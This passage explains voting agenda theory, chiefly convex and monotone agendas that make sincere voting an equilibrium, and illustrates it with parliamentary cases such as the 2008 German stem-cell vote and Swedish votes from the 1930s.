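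Now suppose that 1 meets 3 first, and the winner meets 2. L has no reason to vote for 3, because a win for 1 leads to 1 or 2, while a win for 3 leads to 2 or 3. H likewise has no reason to vote for 1. M's vote is decisive only if the other two split. Whether M then votes for 1 or 3, the voter at the opposite end will help M elect 2 in the last vote. Nobody can gain by voting insincerely.

The two agendas differ in which options remain after the first vote. In the original agenda, members first choose whether to keep 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. The pair 1 and 3 skips the middle option, so a member who votes for it cannot tell which end of the scale will win. When the extremes meet first, members choose whether to keep 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, and neither pair skips an option.

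An agenda is convex if every vote is between two unbroken stretches of the scale, which may overlap. In a sequential knock-out, this means always pairing the lowest and highest remaining options. The next option to enter is then the neighbour of the one that just lost, so with more than three options the chair cannot fix the whole order in advance.

The fee committee would vote like this:

| Vote | For the lower fee | For the higher fee | Fees still available |
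|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 40 | A, B | C, D, E | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| 10 against 40 | A, B, C | D, E | 10, 20, 30 |
| 10 against 30 | A, B | C, D, E | 20, 30 |
| 20 against 30 | A, B, C | D, E | 20 |

Suppose D, who wants 40, voted for 0 in the first vote to set up a weak opponent. Then 0 would win that vote by 3 to 2, 30 would beat 0 and 10, and 20 would beat 30, so the result would still be 20.

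The successive procedure has a convex agenda if each option is at one end of the remaining scale when it comes up. The chair can work from low to high, from high to low, or alternate between the ends. The chair who used this procedure to get fees of 10, 30 and 40 elected had to start with 10 or 20, so a rule that extremes come first would have prevented all three agendas. Bisection is also convex, because a vote between 20 and 30 eliminates everything on the losing side, so voters are choosing between two stretches of the scale.

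No bracket of four options is convex. A convex bracket would have to start with a vote between 1 and 4. If 1 won, voters in the other semi-final would choose between keeping {1, 2} and keeping {1, 3}, and {1, 3} has a gap because it omits 2.

### When some votes need larger majorities

If every vote needs only a simple majority, a convex agenda is enough to remove the incentive to vote insincerely. Requiring larger majorities can bring that incentive back, so Kleiner and Moldovanu add a condition called monotonicity.

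Suppose three voters use the successive procedure in the order 1, 2, 3. Option 1 needs two votes to pass, and option 2 needs all three. One voter likes 1 best, another likes 3 best, and the third, M, ranks them 2, 1, 3. If M votes against 1, it fails. The voter who likes 3 best then blocks 2, so 3 wins, and M would have done better to vote for 1.

The problem disappears if option 1 needs three votes and option 2 needs two. M's vote against 1 then decides the result only if both other voters support 1. In that case they both prefer 2 to 3, so 2 will pass.

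In general, a more extreme move should need at least as many votes as a less extreme one. Take any two votes on the agenda, V and W, where the lower stretch in V ends no higher than the lower stretch in W, and the upper stretch in V starts no higher than the upper stretch in W. Choosing the lower stretch must then need at least as many votes in V as in W. The votes needed for the two sides always add up to one more than the number of voters, so choosing the upper stretch must need at most as many votes in V as in W.

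Nebraska's limits on local property taxes follow this pattern, as Kleiner and Moldovanu describe them. A county can raise the tax in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. A larger rise of up to 5 per cent needs a three-quarters majority, and anything beyond that needs a referendum.

With suitable thresholds, any convex agenda can also reproduce the results of Moulin's median rules with phantom voters. If the higher side needs four members' votes to win each round, the fee committee gets the same result as under the median rule with three phantoms at 0 and one at 40. It chooses 10, whether it uses the successive procedure or pairs the extremes.

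### Why sincere voting is then an equilibrium

Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that if preferences are single-peaked and the agenda is convex and monotone, sincere voting is an equilibrium whatever members believe about one another. If the others vote sincerely, no member would regret a sincere vote even after learning everyone's ranking. This holds whether or not the chair announces the vote counts along the way. With simple majorities, the result is always the Condorcet winner.

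The proof depends on what a member can infer when their vote is decisive. Suppose the fee committee must choose between a lower group (0, 10 and 20) and a higher group (30 and 40). B likes 10 best, so B's sincere vote is for the lower group. If B's vote is decisive, the other members split two to two.

The two who voted for the higher group prefer 20 to 10, and 10 to 0. If the lower group wins, B can guarantee 20 by voting with those two in every later vote. B may do better than that. Since B prefers 20 to both 30 and 40, voting for the higher group cannot help.

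With monotonicity, this argument still holds when the votes need different majorities, because if B's vote was needed to choose the lower group, the others cannot push the result further down without B.

The argument for a sequential knock-out needs an extra step, because the middle options remain available whichever end loses. Kleiner and Moldovanu show that if a member could obtain an option by voting insincerely now, the member could also obtain it, or one at least as good, by voting sincerely now and supporting it later. Their proof covers groups of members acting together, which matters because parties in parliaments coordinate their votes.

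The guarantee depends on how the others vote. Suppose three members use the successive procedure with simple majorities, and one of them, M, prefers option 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. One colleague votes for 1 and then against 2, and the other votes against both. If M votes sincerely, 3 wins, but M could have made 1 win by voting for it. In other equilibria, everyone always votes for the lower side regardless of preference, because no single member can change the result. Kleiner and Moldovanu regard sincere voting as by far the most plausible equilibrium.

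Their result offers another explanation for why researchers seldom find strategic voting. When the agenda is convex, a member who looks ahead may cast the same votes as one who does not.

### Rules that start with the extremes

Several legislatures already follow such an order. The rules of the Bundesrat, the German chamber that represents the states, require that "the first vote shall be on the farthest-reaching proposal", as measured from the status quo. The option furthest from any point on a scale is always at one end, so this rule produces a convex agenda wherever the status quo lies.

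In Rasch's survey, 15 of the 20 legislatures that use the successive procedure start with the most extreme option. Among five that use the sequential knock-out, only Finland does. Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States order their votes by other rules.

In the US Congress, the status quo enters last, so the agenda for a bill and one amendment is convex only if the status quo lies between the two. In the earlier example, the bill sets a fee of 30, the amendment lowers it to 20, and there is no fee at present. The first vote therefore leaves either 0 and 30 or 0 and 20. A member who wants no fee may vote for 30, hoping it will be easier to defeat than 20.

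### Two cases with a convex order

In 2008, the German parliament voted on which embryonic stem cells researchers could import. There were four proposals: a ban, the existing limit of 40 cell lines, a later cut-off date that would allow about 500, and full liberalisation, which would allow about 888. Parties let their members vote as they wished. The parliament used the successive procedure, voting first on full liberalisation, then on the ban, then on the later cut-off date.

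The members rejected 888 by 443 to 126 and the ban by 442 to 118, and then chose 500 over 40 by 346 to 228. Kleiner and Moldovanu examined the 546 members who voted for or against in all three votes:

| Favourite, if sincere | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Against 888 | For 0 | For 40 | 115 |
| 40 | Against 888 | Against 0 | For 40 | 97 |
| 500 | Against 888 | Against 0 | For 500 | 211 |
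| 888 | For 888 | Against 0 | For 500 | 116 |
| None of these patterns | | | | 7 |

Of the 546 observed voting patterns, 539 fit sincere voting with single-peaked preferences. Four of the eight possible patterns fit, so random voting would fit about half the time. The records do not reveal whether members were looking ahead, because strategic members would have voted the same way.

The results are strong evidence that 500 was the Condorcet winner. It beat 40 in a direct vote. The parliament never voted between 500 and 888, but for 500 to lose that vote among the 539 members, at least 154 of the 212 who favoured 0 or 40 would have had to prefer full liberalisation to the more limited change. The order of votes also mattered, because 500 would have failed if the parliament had voted on it first. Only the 211 members who liked it best would have accepted it.

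In the second case, the US Senate decided in 1977 how far below the minimum wage hotels and restaurants could pay tipped workers. A committee proposed 20 per cent, and amendments proposed 50, 40 and 30 per cent, in that order. The first two failed, by 46 to 42 and 47 to 42, and the third passed by 81 to 7. Each vote was between the two most extreme options still available, although the rules of Congress did not require this.

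If preferences were single-peaked, 30 per cent was the Condorcet winner. Everyone who preferred 20 to 40 must also have preferred 30 to 40, so 30 would have beaten 40 by at least 47 to 42. By the same reasoning, it would have beaten 50 by at least 46 to 42. The margins are small, and the inference would have failed if three senators had switched from 20 to 40.

The example comes from a 1994 study by Krishna Ladha, who selected 200 votes from more than 8,000 over eight years. In each series, support for the amendments changed smoothly along the scale, without the sudden swings that strategic voting can cause. But Ladha chose series of comparable votes on the same issue, so the study does not show how often Congress votes in a convex order.

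### Three cases with a gap

The Swiss chamber that represents the cantons voted on a pension reform affecting married women. The options were to keep the existing system, in which a woman's benefits depended mainly on her husband's contributions, to make a moderate change, or to make a radical one by giving each person an individual pension. The radical reform beat the moderate one by 24 to 19, then lost to the existing system by 13 to 30.

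These votes cannot all be sincere if preferences are single-peaked. Anyone who prefers the radical reform to the moderate one must then also prefer it to the status quo, so it should have received at least 24 votes in the second round. At least 11 of its first-round supporters did not vote for it again. Opponents of any reform probably helped to eliminate the moderate option because it was harder to beat.

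The vote counts alone do not prove that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner. It needed 22 of the 43 votes to beat the status quo. The 13 members who supported the radical reform to the end would presumably have voted for the moderate one, so it also needed nine of the 30 who voted for the status quo. Senti, who studied the debate in detail in 1998, concluded that the moderate reform would have had a majority.

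A Swedish case from 1934 closely resembles the three-voter example. Bjurulf and Niemi (1978), in *Strategic Voting in Scandinavian Parliaments*, describe a vote on spending 12.35, 11.35 or 10.35 million crowns to expand the state telephone company. The governing Social Democrats wanted the highest amount and the Conservatives the lowest. The Farmers' and Liberal parties supported the compromise, and neither large party had a majority alone.

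The highest amount was the committee's proposal, so it entered last. In the first vote, the Social Democrats mostly supported the lowest amount, contrary to their own arguments in the debate. The lowest amount beat the compromise by 74 to 42 in the first chamber. The two chambers eventually reached different decisions, and the highest amount won a joint vote. Judging by the parties' stated positions, 11.35 million was very likely the Condorcet winner, meaning that it could have won a majority against either of the other amounts.

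The same tactic failed in 1927, when the parliament considered a grant to the national riflemen's association. The options were 500,000 crowns, 470,000 crowns or nothing. The extra 30,000 was for members aged 12 to 15. The Social Democrats wanted no grant and liked 500,000 least, the Conservatives ranked the options in the opposite order, and the Farmers preferred 470,000.

Each chamber used a convex order, voting first between a grant of 500,000 and no grant. But if the chambers disagreed, their choices went to a joint vote, which could be between the two extremes, with the compromise excluded. In the first chamber, 500,000 won the first vote, then beat 470,000 by 37 to 32 in the second, when 36 of the 39 Social Democrats abstained. The other chamber had chosen no grant, and the Social Democrats expected to win the joint vote with Liberal support.

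Instead, 500,000 won by 197 to 168, so the Social Democrats had helped their least favourite option to win. Bjurulf and Niemi suspect that the Liberals had made a deal with the Conservatives and Farmers, because the Conservatives did not object when the next year's grant left out the money for young riflemen.

Here 470,000 was probably the Condorcet winner, since the parliament had made a similar choice in each of the previous five years. The evidence is weaker than for 1934, because Bjurulf and Niemi had to infer the Liberals' preferences from the debate and from votes that may have been part of a deal.

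These manoeuvres need at least three options, and most votes have only two. Bjurulf and Niemi found three or more options in 46 of about 1,000 Swedish roll calls in 1925–38, in 41 of 388 in 1957–58 and in 104 of 1,245 Finnish ones in 1957–59. In votes with three or more, strategic voting seemed common. In Finland, the centre parties sometimes voted with the Communists to eliminate a Social Democratic proposal before the final vote, when their own proposal entered. So despite Finland's place in Rasch's survey, its parliament did not always pair the extremes first.

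In Norway, which uses the successive procedure, researchers found only one case with more than two options in almost 1,000 roll calls. They suggest that uncertainty about the result pushes parties to settle on two options beforehand. The order of votes has no effect on that earlier bargaining.

### When preferences do not fit the scale

The theorem requires single-peaked preferences, which voters may not have even when the options differ in size. In 1931, the first chamber of the Swedish parliament considered whether to build a hospital in Stockholm as planned, build it without the later stages, or build nothing. Thirty-seven members apparently ranked the cheaper hospital last. Building nothing beat the cheaper hospital by 46 to 41, and the full plan then beat building nothing by 54 to 16. Bjurulf and Niemi estimate from the votes and debate that the cheaper hospital would have beaten the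 full plan by 47 to 37, completing a cycle.

When cycles are possible and members are uncertain, a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone likes it best. Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988), in *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, established this for agendas of the amendment type. A committee of nine illustrates how it can happen. The members know that their preferences follow one of two patterns, but not which:

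| Ranking | X is popular | The group is divided |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 8 | 3 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 2 |
| Z, X, Y | 1 | 4 |

The group votes on X against Y, then on the winner against Z. Suppose X's supporters vote for Y in the first vote, while the others vote sincerely. If the group is divided, Y wins by 5 to 4 and then beats Z. If one of X's supporters had voted for X instead, X would have won the first vote and then lost to Z, the supporters' worst option. If X is popular, no single vote changes the result. Each supporter therefore does best to vote for Y, and Y beats X by 8 to 1 even when eight of the nine members like X best.

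Sincere voting is also an equilibrium here, but the members may not settle on it. A straw poll could help by showing them which pattern they have. Ordeshook and Palfrey found that such non-binding votes can change the final result.

### Voters who learn from each other

The discussion so far assumes that members know their own favourites. But a member of a central bank's committee may want a different interest rate after learning what colleagues know about the economy. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues study this situation in *Voting with interdependent values* (2023).

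Suppose five members can cut, hold or raise the rate, which we place at −1, 0 and 1. Each has private evidence for either a cut or a rise. Each member's ideal point is 40 per cent their own evidence plus 60 per cent the average of the others'. If three members have evidence for a cut, those three have an ideal point of −0.4, so they prefer to hold. If four do, those four have an ideal point of −0.7, so they prefer a cut.

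Pairing the extremes first works well when voters do not know each other's preferences. In the vote between cut and raise, each member votes according to their evidence. The chair then publishes the count, which lets each member work out their own ideal point, and the Condorcet winner wins the last vote. A member who voted against their own evidence would mislead the others and move the result further from what that member wants.

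But if the chair announces only the winner, members cannot distinguish a 3 to 2 split, after which they should hold the rate, from a 4 to 1 split, after which they should cut it. Gershkov and colleagues prove that in such a case no way of voting always finds the Condorcet winner.

The successive procedure fails even if it starts at an extreme and the chair publishes every count. Suppose a committee of five members votes first on whether to cut. If at least three members would vote yes when they have evidence for a cut, the cut passes when exactly three of them have such evidence, although the group should hold. If fewer than three would vote yes on such evidence, the cut fails even when all five have it. A preliminary vote on which end to start from can solve the problem by revealing what members know.

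All of this assumes that each member's evidence only points one way or the other. If evidence can also be strong or weak, members may exaggerate its strength. Gershkov and colleagues show that no procedure can then always find the Condorcet winner given everyone's combined evidence, unless members care only about their own evidence or weigh everyone's evidence equally.

### Who decides what is extreme?

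When the options are fees or budgets, it is obvious which two are at the ends of the order. For other proposals, someone has to judge which two are, and Kleiner and Moldovanu acknowledge that this allows manipulation that a fixed procedural order would prevent.

Members need to agree on the order of the options along the scale, but they can safely disagree about which end to start from. In the stem-cell vote, the parliament treated a ban as more extreme than allowing 500 lines, although 500 is much further from the existing 40 than 0 is. Either option could have come second, because both were at an end of the scale once 888 was eliminated.

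Other proposals cannot be ordered along a line. In 1992, the German parliament considered eight abortion bills that differed in their deadlines, penalties and counselling requirements. *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2022) extends the theorem to preferences that are single-peaked on a tree. If each vote splits the remaining tree into two connected parts, sincere voting is again an equilibrium and elects the Condorcet winner. However, eight bills can form 262,144 different trees, so choosing the right one takes judgement.

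Sometimes an extremes-first order is impossible. The US Supreme Court needs four of its nine votes to hear a case and five to decide it. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, the options from most liberal to most conservative are affirming it, refusing to hear the case, and reversing it. The middle option has to come first, because the court cannot rule on a case it has not agreed to hear. Justices who fear the final ruling can vote against hearing a case they would otherwise accept. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a 1999 study by Caldeira, Wright and Zorn that identified 18 such refusals in 1982.

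Misjudging which options are extreme does less harm in a sequential knock-out than in the successive procedure. In the successive procedure, members who vote sincerely may reject a Condorcet winner that comes up too early. In a sequential knock-out, the mistake can give some members a reason to vote insincerely, but the Condorcet winner can lose only if they do so.
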